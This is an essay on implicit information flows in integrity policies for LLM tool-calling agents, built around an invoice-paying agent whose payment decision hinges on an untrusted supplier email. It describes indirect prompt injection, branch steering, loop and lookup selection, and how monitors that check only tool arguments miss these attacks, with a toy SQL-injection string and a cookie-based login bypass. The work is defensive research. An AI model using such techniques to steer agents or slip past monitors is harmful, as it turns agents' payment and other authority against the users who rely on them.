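# Implicit flows under integrity policies: when untrusted data selects which trusted action runs

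## Integrity labels, branches and tool-calling agents

An integrity policy states which sources may influence which data and actions. The simplest policies sort sources into trusted and untrusted, and keep untrusted data away from important actions, such as payments. Untrusted data can become part of an action, as when a forged account number is used in a bank transfer. It can also determine which action runs without becoming part of it, which computer scientists call an implicit flow and have studied since the 1970s. Implicit flows have become a practical problem again with agents built on large language models, which read other people's mail and web pages and also have the authority to act.

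Suppose a user tells an accounts agent, "If the supplier's email says the goods have shipped, pay invoice 4411 for 2,400 euros; otherwise hold it." The payee and amount come from the company's own trusted ledger. The email comes from outside, and whoever controls the supplier's mailbox can write anything in it. The user specified both possible outcomes, and nothing from the email is copied into the payment order, but the email still determines whether the agent pays the 2,400 euros.

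### Labels and Biba's rule

An integrity label on a value records how far to trust the value's sources. The basic scheme has two labels, trusted (T, or high integrity) and untrusted (U, or low integrity). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) writes the order between them as T ⊑ U. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data may flow only to places that accept it. When a program computes a value from several inputs, the value takes the join (⊔) of their labels, which is T if every input is T and U otherwise. If the agent added a shipping fee from the email to the ledger's 2,400 euros, the total would be untrusted.

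The notation varies between papers. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, call the two points untainted and tainted, and also describe finer labels that list everyone who may have modified a value. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, put the most trusted data at the top of the order, so they combine two labels by taking the lower one, where Costa and colleagues take the higher. Both conventions give the combined value the same level of trust.

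Kenneth Biba set out the rule behind these labels in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force. Under its strict policy, a running program may observe only data at its own integrity level or above, modify only data at its own level or below, and invoke only programs at its own level or below. Information therefore never flows from a lower level to a higher one. With just two labels, trusted and untrusted, this means that untrusted data must not influence anything that requires trust.

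Biba's definitions cover branches. He defines observation as testing information in a way that leads the observer to a choice, so a high-integrity payment program that tests an email for the word "shipped" has observed low-integrity data. The strict policy forbids this test even if the program copies nothing from the email. Biba also treats invocation as a special case of modification, because a program's state depends on the fact that it was invoked.

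The strict policy prevents a program from reading a great deal of data. Biba also described a softer policy, the low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read less trusted data but lowers the program's integrity level to that of the least trusted data it has read. Under this policy the accounts agent could open the email but could then no longer pay anybody. Biba thought the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a program can lose access to objects it needs and can recover only by starting again. Some monitors for language-model agents use a similar mechanism, the context label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far.

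Much of the later theory concerns confidentiality, but it also applies to integrity. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with seeing that integrity mirrors confidentiality, since confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from coming from the wrong sources. They also point out that the symmetry is incomplete, because a program can ruin integrity by computing something wrongly, with no outsider involved. Labels do not catch such errors. If a clerk types 24,000 instead of 2,400 into the ledger, the wrong figure is still labeled as trusted.

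### What counts as influence

Noninterference gives "influence" an exact meaning. For integrity, it is the property that changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted results. Li and colleagues state it for a program f that takes an untrusted input u and a trusted input t, and returns an untrusted result c and a trusted result d. In slightly adapted notation, f is noninterfering when:

for all u, u′ and t: if f(u, t) = (c, d), then f(u′, t) = (c′, d) for some c′

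The untrusted result may change from c to c′, but d must stay the same. One checks this by comparing two runs that differ only in their untrusted input. Suppose the accounts agent runs twice with the same instruction and ledger, but the email reports shipment in the first run and a delay in the second. The agent pays in the first run and holds the payment in the second. If the payment counts as a trusted result, the agent violates noninterference, and inspecting the payment order will not show why, because every field in it is correct.

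Language models complicate the comparison, since the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a small formal language for writing agents, therefore compares probability distributions instead of single outcomes. When two inputs differ only in their untrusted part, the distributions over trusted results must match, apart from an allowance for runs that never finish. The statistical distance between the two distributions can be at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. The same allowance covers runs that a monitor stops for breaking a policy. This is conventional in the field, but it matters for an invoice, because a payment that the monitor has stopped looks to the supplier much like a payment on hold.

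### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, separated the two routes by which one value can affect another. Let x be an untrusted value that is either 0 or 1:

```
a := x
y := 1
if x = 0
    then y := 0
```

The first line copies x into a, which is an explicit flow. The other three lines, an example from Denning and Denning, contain an implicit flow from x to y. The program writes only the constants 1 and 0 into y, and both come from the programmer, yet y ends up equal to x. Denning and Denning define a flow as explicit when the operations that produce it do not depend on the value of x. A flow is implicit when a statement moves some other value into y (here the constant 0) but x determines whether that statement executes.

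When x = 1, the assignment in the last line never runs, but y still ends up equal to x. A skipped step therefore influences the result as much as an executed one. If 1 means "hold" and 0 means "pay", the three lines become the invoice instruction, with the email as x.

Tracking labels through copies and calculations finds the flow into a but misses the flow into y. To find both, a checker also needs a program-counter label, which is the combined label of all the decisions that led to the current step. (A processor's program counter holds the address of the next instruction.) The label starts out trusted. At a branch, the checker joins it with the condition's label and treats the result as an extra input to every step inside the branch. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that the checker can restore the old label after the branch, because the next statement runs whichever way the condition went.

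Girrens and Wang apply this to plans made of tool calls. The label of a step, in their scheme, is the program-counter label joined with the labels of all the step's arguments. For the payment of invoice 4411, the two ways of counting give different answers:

- arguments only: payee ⊔ amount = T ⊔ T = T
- with the program-counter label: email's answer ⊔ payee ⊔ amount = U ⊔ T ⊔ T = U

A monitor that inspects arguments alone lets the payment through. One that keeps a program-counter label, and requires trusted influence on payments, refuses it.

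A runtime monitor can check only the branch that a run takes, and Sabelfeld and Myers note that it has nothing to check when an assignment is skipped. A compiler can examine both branches before the program runs. Li and colleagues give an example in Jif, a variant of Java with labels, where the compiler rejects an assignment of the constant "true" to a trusted variable because the assignment is inside a branch that depends on an untrusted variable.

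Denning and Denning showed that no check made before a program runs can identify exactly the programs whose executions are safe, since such a check would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their checker therefore rejects some safe programs to avoid accepting unsafe ones. If a policy forbids flows from z to y, for example, the checker rejects "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z", although the assignment can never run.

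### Agents that call tools

A large language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, which are ordinary functions such as "read email" or "pay invoice". The model can then respond with a tool call, which is a request to run one of these functions with specified arguments. The surrounding application parses the request, and Costa and colleagues stress that the application, not the model, executes the call or declines to. In an agent loop, the application sends the model the conversation so far, executes any call it returns, appends the result to the conversation and repeats until the model produces a final answer. The accounts agent might make two calls before reporting back, one to fetch the email and one to pay or hold the invoice. A policy check fits naturally between the request and its execution. Costa and colleagues put one there for what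 they call consequential actions, and permit such a call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments carry the label T.

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. In a direct attack, the attacker types the instruction into the model's prompt. In an indirect attack, which matters more for agents, the attacker plants it in an email, web page or file that the agent later opens. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers can fix by sending commands and data separately. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), language models offer no such separation because they predict the next token, or fragment of text, without distinguishing instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the centre's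 warning that the weakness may never go away entirely, and its advice to concentrate on limiting the damage. An email to the accounts agent could contain an injection, such as an order to pay a different account. It could also falsely state that the goods have shipped. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch that statement, because it contains none.

If an agent uses one model for everything, the same model reads untrusted email and can call the payment tool. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, decides which tool calls the agent makes and never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software between them stores each value under a name such as $VAR1 and shows the planner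 only the name, so the planner can have an email summarized and the summary displayed without reading either. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The software can then verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

The invoice question fits that exception because its only valid answers are yes and no, so the answer cannot contain an injected paragraph. But Girrens and Wang give the quarantined model's output the label of what the model read, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted, and by the same reasoning so is a one-word answer. If the agent branches on that answer, the payment runs under an untrusted program-counter label. Biba's rule forbids this unless the policy provides for endorsement, an explicit step that relabels the answer as trusted for this one use.

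## How untrusted data selects a trusted action

Selection is an implicit flow in which untrusted data determines which consequential action runs, whether it runs, how often or in what order, while every argument of every call stays trusted. A consequential action is an operation, such as a payment, that the policy allows only trusted data to influence. Many other implicit flows affect only unimportant things, such as the wording of a log entry. An action is a tool together with its arguments, so paying one supplier and paying another are different actions.

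To make this exact, write A(u, t) for the list of consequential calls that a program makes, in order and with their arguments, when its untrusted input is u and its trusted input is t. The untrusted input selects if both of these hold:

- A(u, t) ≠ A(u′, t) for some u, u′ and t
- every argument in both lists carries the label T when a checker tracks labels through copies and calculations only

The inequality means that noninterference fails, where the trusted result is the list of calls. The condition on arguments excludes cases where untrusted data entered a call through an explicit flow. For the accounts agent, t is the user's instruction and the ledger, u is the email, and the two lists are "pay invoice 4411" and "hold invoice 4411". If a language model is involved, we compare probability distributions over lists instead.

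### The general check

The definition compares two runs, but a monitor sees only one, so practical policies work with labels. Let pc be the program-counter label, ℓ(a) the label of an argument a, and R(f) the least trusted label that action f accepts. A call to f with arguments a₁ to aₙ may go ahead if:

pc ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊑ R(f)

Girrens and Wang build this check into SPA, their agent system. Whoever deploys the agent sets the requirement for each tool. The combined label meets the requirement only if each part does, so one can test the parts separately. If paying requires trusted influence, R(pay) is T. For invoice 4411, the payee and the amount pass because both are trusted and T ⊑ T. The call fails only on its condition, because the answer from the email is untrusted and U ⊑ T is false.

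SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it. Both branches get the condition's label, because the check happens before either branch is chosen. The policy might well allow untrusted data to influence holding an invoice, in which case that branch passes. But SPA rejects the whole plan if any tool call in it fails the check, so the agent neither pays nor holds the invoice, and never opens the email. SPA also doesn't return the plan to the planner for correction, because repeated revisions in response to failed checks might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

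Other systems fill in the formula differently. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) replaces pc with the label of the context that generated the call. *Trident* (2026) leaves the decision out of the labels. Its monitor checks each argument against a requirement specific to that argument, and accepts an untrusted amount if it is under a cap. Separate budgets limit how much information from untrusted data may reach the planner for control flow. This design avoids label creep, in which labels grow more restrictive as a run goes on. But the labels alone then no longer prevent the email from determining what happens to invoice 4411, so the system has to rely on the budgets for that.

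### Which, whether, how often and in what order

In this program the email determines which of two consequential actions runs:

```
if email.shipped
    then pay(invoice_4411)
    else cancel(order_4411)
```

Without the second branch, the email determines only whether one action runs:

```
if email.shipped
    then pay(invoice_4411)
```

Preventing an action matters as much as causing one. For example, a competitor who got into the supplier's mailbox could use this program to block the supplier's payment.

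The action that untrusted data switches off may be a safety check. MITRE's *CWE-807*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, includes a medical-records program that looks for a browser cookie named "authenticated". If the cookie is missing, the program asks for a password and stops if the login fails. If the cookie is present, the program skips the password check and displays the patient's history. The browser keeps cookies on the user's own machine, so an attacker can simply set this one to 1. (The request also supplies the patient's number, so the program has an untrusted argument as well.)

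A careless use of the program-counter label would miss the implicit flow in this program. The command that displays the history comes after the branch, where a checker would normally restore the trusted label. But a failed login ends the program, so whether the display command runs depends on the cookie, and the checker must keep the untrusted label.

A loop over an untrusted list lets the list's author determine how often an action runs:

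```
for each parcel in email.parcels
    do pay(courier, 12)
```

The courier's account and the fee of 12 euros come from a trusted contract, and nothing from the list enters the call. If the email lists 3 parcels, the agent pays 36 euros, and if it lists 300, the agent pays 3,600. Each payment looks like a legitimate one. Girrens and Wang therefore join the collection's label to the program-counter label for everything inside the loop, even if the loop body never mentions the current item. MITRE's catalog entry *Unchecked Input for Loop Condition* covers programs that fail to check the inputs controlling a loop, and gives denial of service through excessive looping as the typical result.

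Finally, untrusted data can determine only the order:

```
if email.urgent = "4411"
    then pay(invoice_4411); pay(invoice_4412)
    else pay(invoice_4412); pay(invoice_4411)
```

The definition compares ordered lists of calls because order can affect the outcome. Both branches contain the same two payments, but in opposite orders. Suppose the account holds 3,000 euros, invoice 4411 is for 2,400 and invoice 4412 is for 1,800. Only the first payment clears, so the choice of branch determines which invoice is paid. A monitor that compared only the set of calls in each branch would find no difference.

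The general check handles all these programs in the same way, because each makes a payment under an untrusted program-counter label. Simpler safeguards miss some of them. A cap on the size of a single payment doesn't prevent 300 small ones, and a cap on the total doesn't control which supplier gets paid first.

### Selection by lookup

A program can also choose between actions without any branch or loop in its text:

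```
actions := { "shipped": pay, "delayed": hold }
actions[email.status](invoice_4411)
```

The email supplies a key, the table returns a function, and the program calls it. The lookup selects which code runs, as a branch does, but a checker that raises the program-counter label only at branches and loops will miss it. The checker also has to give the returned function the combined label of the table and the key, and include that label in the program-counter label for the call. An agent's software does something similar when it takes a tool name from a model's output and looks up the function to run.

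How much the key can do depends on what the table contains. With the two entries above, the worst an email can do is pick the wrong one. Many programming languages also let a program look up any loaded class or function by name, a feature known as reflection. MITRE's *Use of Externally-Controlled Input to Select Classes or Code ('Unsafe Reflection')* describes programs that let outside input make this choice without restricting it enough. According to GCVE's *CWE 470*, a fuller copy of the same entry, an attacker could then create paths through the program that its developer never intended, including some that bypass authentication.

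### Neighboring attacks

A corrupted argument is the easiest related problem to distinguish from selection, because checking the arguments alone finds it. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and stores its details, including an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent carries out exactly the steps the user wanted but sends the money to the attacker. The attacker only had to put a value in the right field, without giving the agent any instructions. In selection, the fields are correct, but the attacker influences which step the agent chooses.

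*PEP 675* (Srinivasan and Bleaney, 2021), a design document for the Python language, proposes a type called LiteralString that blocks injected code, which changes the program itself, but lets untrusted data select between queries the programmer wrote. The type accepts only strings made from text in the program's own source code. In the document's example, a program builds a database query by pasting in a user's identifier. An attacker who enters "user123; DROP TABLE data;" gets the database to delete the table, a command the programmer never wrote. LiteralString rejects this query, but it accepts one to which the program adds " LIMIT 1" when a certain condition holds, whatever the origin of that condition, because the programmer wrote both versions. The designers intended this, and they count such conditional additions among the harmless idioms that existing tools wrongly flag.

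Control-flow integrity is the property that execution stays within paths fixed in advance. In the classic breach, an attacker overwrites a function's return address, and the processor jumps to code that the program would never have run at that point. A defense works out the permitted jumps beforehand and blocks all others. It would allow the accounts agent to run either "pay" or "hold", since both are on permitted paths and the property doesn't restrict who chooses between them.

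*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the term "control-flow integrity" to agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent has this property if the planner fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditional logic. The values that the conditions test fall under a separate property, data flow security. An attacker who changes one of these values can therefore send the agent down the worse of two approved paths without violating control-flow integrity. The paper calls this attack branch steering.

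A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. The standard example is a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The accounts agent can also be a confused deputy, because it has the authority to pay and the supplier does not. The idea overlaps with selection, but "confused deputy" describes whose authority an attacker exploits, while selection describes how the attacker's data takes effect. In the compiler's case, the data takes effect through a corrupted argument, the file name.

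Because of this difference, the usual remedy for the compiler does not help with invoice 4411. That remedy makes the user hand over a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler writes with the user's authority instead of its own. The supplier's email names no account or file for which anyone could demand a permission, and the user did authorize the payment, on a condition.

Some accounts of agent security do not clearly cover untrusted data that selects a trusted action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires three properties. Instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and data flow integrity restricts where the data in a tool call may come from. Under judgment integrity, an agent's decision may depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data and must not change under irrelevant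 manipulation. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay for goods once they ship, and an email falsely reports that they have. The payment traces back to the user, and the payee and amount come from the ledger. The shipment status is the only task-relevant content in the email, so judgment integrity allows the decision to depend on it. On a literal reading, the false report violates none of the three properties, even though it determines whether the agent pays.

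### Hard cases

Suppose a program tests the email and then pays invoice 4411 in both branches. The two lists of calls are identical, so by the definition there is no selection. The general check still rejects the payment, because both branches carry the email's label and the checker never compares what they do. A programmer can remove this false alarm by deleting the unnecessary test.

*Liberalizing Dependency* (Chaudhuri, 2010) discusses a similar case, in which functions take a protected input, ignore it and always return the same constant. A standard strict type system (a set of rules that a compiler enforces) rejects these functions. Chaudhuri's more liberal rules accept them because the functions neither release the protected value nor branch on it. Those rules would not cover a program that tests the email and pays either way, because that program branches on the email.

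Untrusted data can also affect whether an action runs when both branches are identical. SPA's interpreter stops the whole query when a value does not have its declared format. In an agent that works this way, an odd email might lead the quarantined model to return something other than yes or no. The run would then end before either payment, so the email would have determined whether the agent pays. This is not a violation under definitions of noninterference that make allowance for unfinished runs.

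An allowlist is a harder case. Suppose the agent takes a payee's name from the email and compares it with a list of 40 approved suppliers:

```
for each entry in approved
    if entry = email.payee then payee := entry
pay(payee, 2400)
```

The program makes the payment using the entry from the company's own trusted list, never the string from the email. But a different email would have led to a different payee, so the lists of calls would differ, which makes this selection. Whoever writes the email can't name an arbitrary account but can still choose among the 40 entries on the list, which is enough for one approved supplier to collect money owed to another.

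A checker that follows only copies will label the payee as trusted if the program returns the list's string and untrusted if it returns the email's string, even though the two strings are identical. Some Python type checkers go further and in effect relabel the untrusted string as trusted. Srinivasan and Bleaney note that after a test such as `s == "bar"`, these checkers treat `s` itself as the literal `"bar"`, which `LiteralString` then accepts. This may be sensible, and GitHub's *User-controlled data used in permissions check* recommends checking input against a fixed list of expected values. But it lets untrusted data determine which of the listed values the program uses, and programmers can allow this in ordinary code without anyone noticing.

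The hardest case repeats such a test for every character:

```
copy := ""
for each c in email.account
    if c = "0" then copy := copy + "0"
    if c = "1" then copy := copy + "1"
    ...
    if c = "9" then copy := copy + "9"
pay(copy, 2400)
```

Every digit in the copy comes from the program's own text, so a checker that follows only copies and calculations labels the result as trusted, even though it is the attacker's account number. Srinivasan and Bleaney give a version of this trick as a known limitation of LiteralString. Their function looks up each letter in a table that maps "A" to "A", "B" to "B" and so on, then joins the results. The type checker accepts any resulting string.

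By the definition above, this is still selection, since the call's argument is trusted as far as explicit flows go, but in effect the argument is corrupted. I see no sharp line between selection and corruption, only a difference in how many alternatives are available. A choice among k alternatives conveys at most log₂ k bits. This limit is one bit for the shipping question, a little over five for the allowlist, and about 66 for an account number of 20 free digits.

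Chaudhuri draws the same contrast with a pair of functions. One copies its whole protected input to its output, and the other tests the input and returns a single bit about it. Security researchers have traditionally treated both as equally unsafe, because an attacker might repeat the one-bit leak until the whole value is out. Chaudhuri replies that such attacks are often complex and seem rare in code the attacker did not write. Srinivasan and Bleaney likewise designed LiteralString to catch honest mistakes, not to stop a malicious developer. But honest programs do sometimes copy text this way. For example, software that converts text between character sets often looks up each character in a table.

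The general check rejects the shipping question, the allowlist and the digit-by-digit copy because it doesn't measure how much the untrusted data determines. A checker that follows only explicit flows accepts all three. The budgets in *Trident* are meant as a middle ground between these two approaches.

### Perl's taint mode

The programming language Perl has a widely available checker, taint mode, that by design lets untrusted data select which trusted action runs. It starts automatically when a program runs with more privileges than the user who launched it, and a programmer can also turn it on. According to Perl's security manual, perlsec, the interpreter then marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input as tainted, which corresponds to the label U. If a program tries to use tainted data in a shell command or to modify a file, Perl stops it with an error such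 as "Insecure dependency".

Perl is normally cautious about spreading the mark. If any part of an expression is tainted, Perl may treat the whole expression as tainted. The manual makes an exception for the conditional expression, which picks one of two values depending on a test. With it, the invoice program might look like this:

```
$verb = $email_says_shipped ? "pay" : "hold";
system "/usr/local/bin/ledger", $verb, "4411";
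```

The condition is tainted but $verb is not, so Perl runs the ledger command once the program has set a safe search path for commands. The manual's justification is that the conditional expression is equivalent to an if statement that assigns one constant or the other, so "it doesn't make sense" for the result to be tainted. The two forms are equivalent, but Denning and Denning would conclude that both contain an implicit flow. Perl misses the flow in the if statement because it has no program-counter label, and the exception makes it treat the conditional expression the same way.

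In another example from the manual, `$bad = ($arg, 23)`, the variable `$arg` is tainted. Perl discards `$arg` and always stores 23, yet it marks `$bad` as tainted. In the invoice program, `$verb` is clean even though the tainted value completely determines it.

Perl's change history lists a patch on taintedness and the conditional expression, dated September 1, 2004. In Perl's *tainted values in ternary conditional*, a user of version 5.8.8 reported that the result was sometimes tainted, contrary to the manual, and a developer who ran the user's tests in 2011 confirmed the mismatch. Both treated the extra tainting as a discrepancy to fix in either the code or the manual.

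Perl's taint mode also doesn't stop untrusted data from selecting a function by name. A program can call a function whose name is in a variable, and Perl does not check whether that variable is tainted. The manual advises extra care "unless you want external data to affect your control flow", since an outsider may be able to call functions beyond the program's own, including one that runs arbitrary shell commands. It says taint mode is meant to prevent stupid mistakes, not to replace thought.

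Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani left out implicit flows for a different reason in *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (2008). They wanted to guarantee that trusted files never contain untrusted values, but they judged noninterference too difficult to enforce on a commercial operating system, where trusted code constantly has to react to its surroundings. Their formal language has no conditionals. To analyze a program with a branch, they drop the condition and treat both branches as running side by side. For invoice 4411, the analysis would contain a payment and a hold, both built from trusted values, and no trace of the email.

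Some deployed tools look for selection by untrusted data in particular places. GitHub's *User-controlled bypass of sensitive method* documents a rule for CodeQL, a program that searches source code for security flaws. The rule flags Java code in which user-controlled data determines whether a login check runs, such as code that skips the login because of a cookie's value. GitHub rates the rule's precision as medium, compared with high for its rule on user data in permission checks. It includes the permission rule in its code-scanning set, but the login rule only in its extended security and quality sets.

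## Whether a choice among intended actions does harm

The manual for Perl's taint mode treats it as correct that tainted data can decide between two trusted commands. Costa and colleagues likewise chose a guarantee that omits implicit flows for FIDES, their agent planner. The case for ignoring implicit flows under an integrity policy goes like this:

1. The program's author is trustworthy.
2. Every branch therefore does something the author intended.
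3. An attacker who controls a condition therefore gains only a choice among intended outcomes.
4. It is therefore enough to track data that the program copies or computes with, since only such data can produce an outcome nobody intended.

The user wrote both possible actions for invoice 4411, "pay" and "hold", so a false email can at worst cause the wrong one to run. If the email could also set the payee and the amount, an attacker might use it to empty the account.

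### Trusted files on Windows Vista

Windows Vista gives every process and file an integrity label. A process cannot write to a file with a higher label but, unlike in Biba's strict policy, it may read a file with a lower one. The web browser runs at Low, so the files it downloads are also labeled Low, and a virus running inside it cannot overwrite the user's own files, which are labeled Medium.

Chaudhuri and colleagues show how this protection fails when a trusted process takes part in the attack. In their example, the browser saves a virus as setup.exe. An administrator raises the file's label to High and runs it, and the virus erases the user's home directory. Vista's access checks make such attacks impossible without a trusted process, so it is enough to check the trusted code, and Chaudhuri and colleagues designed a type checker to do this. If all trusted code passes, a file that the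 programmer has declared trusted never contains a value from a less trusted source, whatever untrusted code runs alongside. They call this property data-flow integrity.

They defend the decision to ignore implicit flows with a short program, slightly adapted here, in which x is untrusted and w is trusted:

```
if x = 0
    then w := 0
    else w := 1
```

The program violates noninterference because x determines w, but it satisfies data-flow integrity because both constants come from trusted code. One can still prove that w always contains 0 or 1. If the program used `w := x` instead, w could contain anything, and data-flow integrity would fail. "A choice among intended outcomes" can therefore be defined exactly: some statement about w stays true whatever the attacker does.

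A ban on implicit flows can also interfere with security checks. When a program checks whether a write is permitted and the result depends on labels that change as the system runs, an outsider may influence what trusted code does next. Chaudhuri makes a similar point about web applications that inspect a visitor's input and reject dangerous strings. The inspection keeps bad data out but also makes the program's behavior depend on that data.

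Chaudhuri and colleagues call implicit flows a serious concern in many applications. They recommend enforcing data-flow integrity in the operating system and stronger properties, such as noninterference, in individual applications. An agent that pays invoices is an application, so the argument about Vista doesn't settle what the agent should do.

### Weak security

Chaudhuri's more general defense builds on weak security, a property that Dennis Volpano defined. Each run of a program yields a straight-line program, which has no branches and consists of the assignments and outputs that the run executed, without the conditions. The original program is weakly secure if every such straight-line program satisfies noninterference.

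*Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, gives an example program that sets a public variable, l, to 1 or 2 depending on a secret, and then outputs it. Each run leaves either the commands "set l to 1, output l" or the commands "set l to 2, output l". Neither sequence refers to the secret, so the program passes. The paper is about secrets but notes that its approach suits integrity equally well. The invoice instruction leaves either "pay invoice 4411" or "hold invoice 4411", neither of which refers to the email, so it passes too.

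Weak security is not just a looser form of noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other. The following program satisfies noninterference but is not weakly secure:

```
if email.amount = 2400
    then pay(payee, email.amount)
    else pay(payee, 2400)
```

It pays 2,400 euros whatever the email contains. But without its condition, the first branch pays any amount the email names.

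Chaudhuri thinks explicit flows deserve more attention because an attacker can exploit them "parametrically", meaning the same attack works for any value. He doesn't propose giving up noninterference altogether. One of his languages has an operation that weakens the protection of a single chosen value, so the program may branch on it but not copy it out. The types then record which results depend on the weakened value, and noninterference still holds for the rest.

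Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009), in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, treat implicit flows differently depending on who wrote the code. They recommend tracking them in malicious code, whose author can build branches to exploit them. In nonmalicious code they find implicit flows "often harmless", because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. They still account for some control flow there, by combining a check of explicit flows with a search for certain patterns in the program's graph. They report promising first results on industrial code for secure logging and for cleaning input.

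### False alarms

Tools that track implicit flows also raise many false alarms. In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues ran one such tool, JLift, on Java code for three login methods for the remote-access protocol SSH and three cryptographic routines. They marked passwords, keys and similar data as secret, and checked by hand whether each flow JLift reported could occur in a real run. Of JLift's 887 alarms, 870 were for implicit flows, and 725 of those were false. All 17 alarms for explicit flows were real.

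Five out of six implicit-flow alarms were false, and King and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools don't look for implicit flows. But 145 of the 162 real leaks were implicit, so a tool that followed only copies would have missed 89 percent of them. Most of the real implicit leaks were technical violations, however. Some revealed that a username was valid, but only to someone who had already given the right password.

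Most of the false alarms involved exceptions, the errors that interrupt a Java program when, for example, it reads past the end of an array. Almost any line can raise one, and if the line follows a test of a secret, the exception could reveal the result of the test. About 85 percent of the alarms about exceptions were false. Ordinary conditional statements caused 46 alarms, of which 14 were false. The branch on the supplier's email is an ordinary conditional, so the overall false-alarm rate overstates the share of false alarms to expect from checks on such branches.

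Programmers who have to satisfy a strict checker find ways around it. King and colleagues examined Civitas, a voting system with more than 13,000 lines of Jif, and found 568 empty exception handlers. In 429 of them, the programmers had named the exception "imposs", for "impossible".

King and colleagues studied only secrets. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 vulnerable programs, including some with integrity problems. In 19 of them, for example, an attacker's string could reach a function that executes text as code. The study distinguishes observable implicit flows, in which a step runs because of a sensitive value, from hidden ones, in which a step does not run because of that value. Tracking explicit flows alone was enough for most of the programs. Some privacy-related code also required tracking observable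 implicit flows, but tracking hidden flows exposed no further problems. Tracking implicit flows increased label creep by more than 40 percent.

This is good evidence that explicit flows account for most code injection. It is much weaker evidence about selection, because the integrity policies Staicu and colleagues used covered only outside data reaching a function that runs code or a text-matching step that an attacker can make extremely slow. An attacker has to deliver a string to either one, and programs usually pass strings along by copying them. A program that let an outsider trigger the wrong payment would not have violated these policies.

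### When the choice itself is the harm

An intended action can do harm if the agent takes it in the wrong circumstances, and the case for ignoring implicit flows overlooks this. The user wanted the agent to pay invoice 4411 if the goods had shipped and to hold it otherwise. If the agent pays while the goods are still in the supplier's warehouse, the company can lose 2,400 euros. The proof about w doesn't rule out this loss, because if 0 means "pay" and 1 means "hold", w will always contain one of the two but may contain the wrong one.

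The argument that implicit flows are inefficient is also stronger for secrecy than for integrity. A thief who learns one bit of a 128-bit key still has 2¹²⁷ keys to try, but a supplier who controls one bit of the accounts agent's behavior gets the whole payment. Capping the bits of influence limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how much harm the worst one can do.

A defender can reply that the user chose to rely on the supplier's word, so if the supplier lies, the mistake was to believe it, and tracking labels won't make the email true. This is right about invoice 4411, where the instruction itself names the email. But programmers often don't notice what a branch depends on. In the medical-records program from MITRE's catalog, a browser cookie determined whether the program asked for a password, and presumably nobody had decided to let patients set the cookie themselves.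 A checker that tracks implicit flows would at least make somebody make that decision openly.

Nor is it enough to track copied data, because a program can build arbitrary data out of choices. The digit-by-digit copy of an account number did this with comparisons, and a loop can do it by counting:

```
total := 0
for each parcel in email.parcels
    do total := total + 12
pay(courier, total)
```

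The program only adds the constant 12, so a checker that follows copies and calculations labels the total as trusted. Yet whoever writes the email can obtain any multiple of 12 euros by listing enough parcels. If the programmer had written `12 * length(email.parcels)`, the same checker would have labeled the same total as untrusted. Eric Bodden (2013), in *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows*, describes an equivalent way to leak data from a phone, in which an app sends the number 123 by sending the word "hello" 123 times.

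The defenders answer that honest programmers rarely write such code, but a single comparison in an honest program may be enough to reveal a secret if outsiders can run it repeatedly. King and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether a secret number is greater than a number the caller supplies. A caller can find any secret below a million in 20 calls by halving the remaining range each time. An agent that reads new mail every day also gives outsiders repeated attempts, because it makes a new choice for each email.

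### Plans that nobody reviewed

The case for ignoring implicit flows assumes that an author intended every branch, which may not hold when a language model writes a plan for a single request. Suppose the user says only "pay invoice 4411 if the supplier's email says the goods have shipped", and the planner adds a second branch that cancels the order if they haven't. The user never asked for the cancellation. The plan isn't malicious code in Russo and colleagues' sense, because the planner hadn't read any untrusted text, but no trustworthy author has thought it through either. A competitor who has access to the supplier's mailbox and guesses that such a branch might exist can now cancel the order by reporting a delay, without having written the branch.

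Defenders can point out that human programmers also ship branches nobody has considered carefully, especially for handling errors. They can add that the list of permitted tools limits what any branch can do, and that a user can approve a plan before it runs. Approval seems realistic for a plan of two calls, but less so for one of fifty. If the planner has already read untrusted text, an attacker may have influenced the branches. The plan then resembles malicious code, for which Russo and colleagues recommend tracking implicit flows.

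### Where integrity stops mirroring confidentiality

Most of this debate is about secrets, and its participants apply their conclusions to integrity by symmetry. Li and colleagues argue that integrity defined this way is weaker than people want, because noninterference controls where data flows but not what a program does with it.

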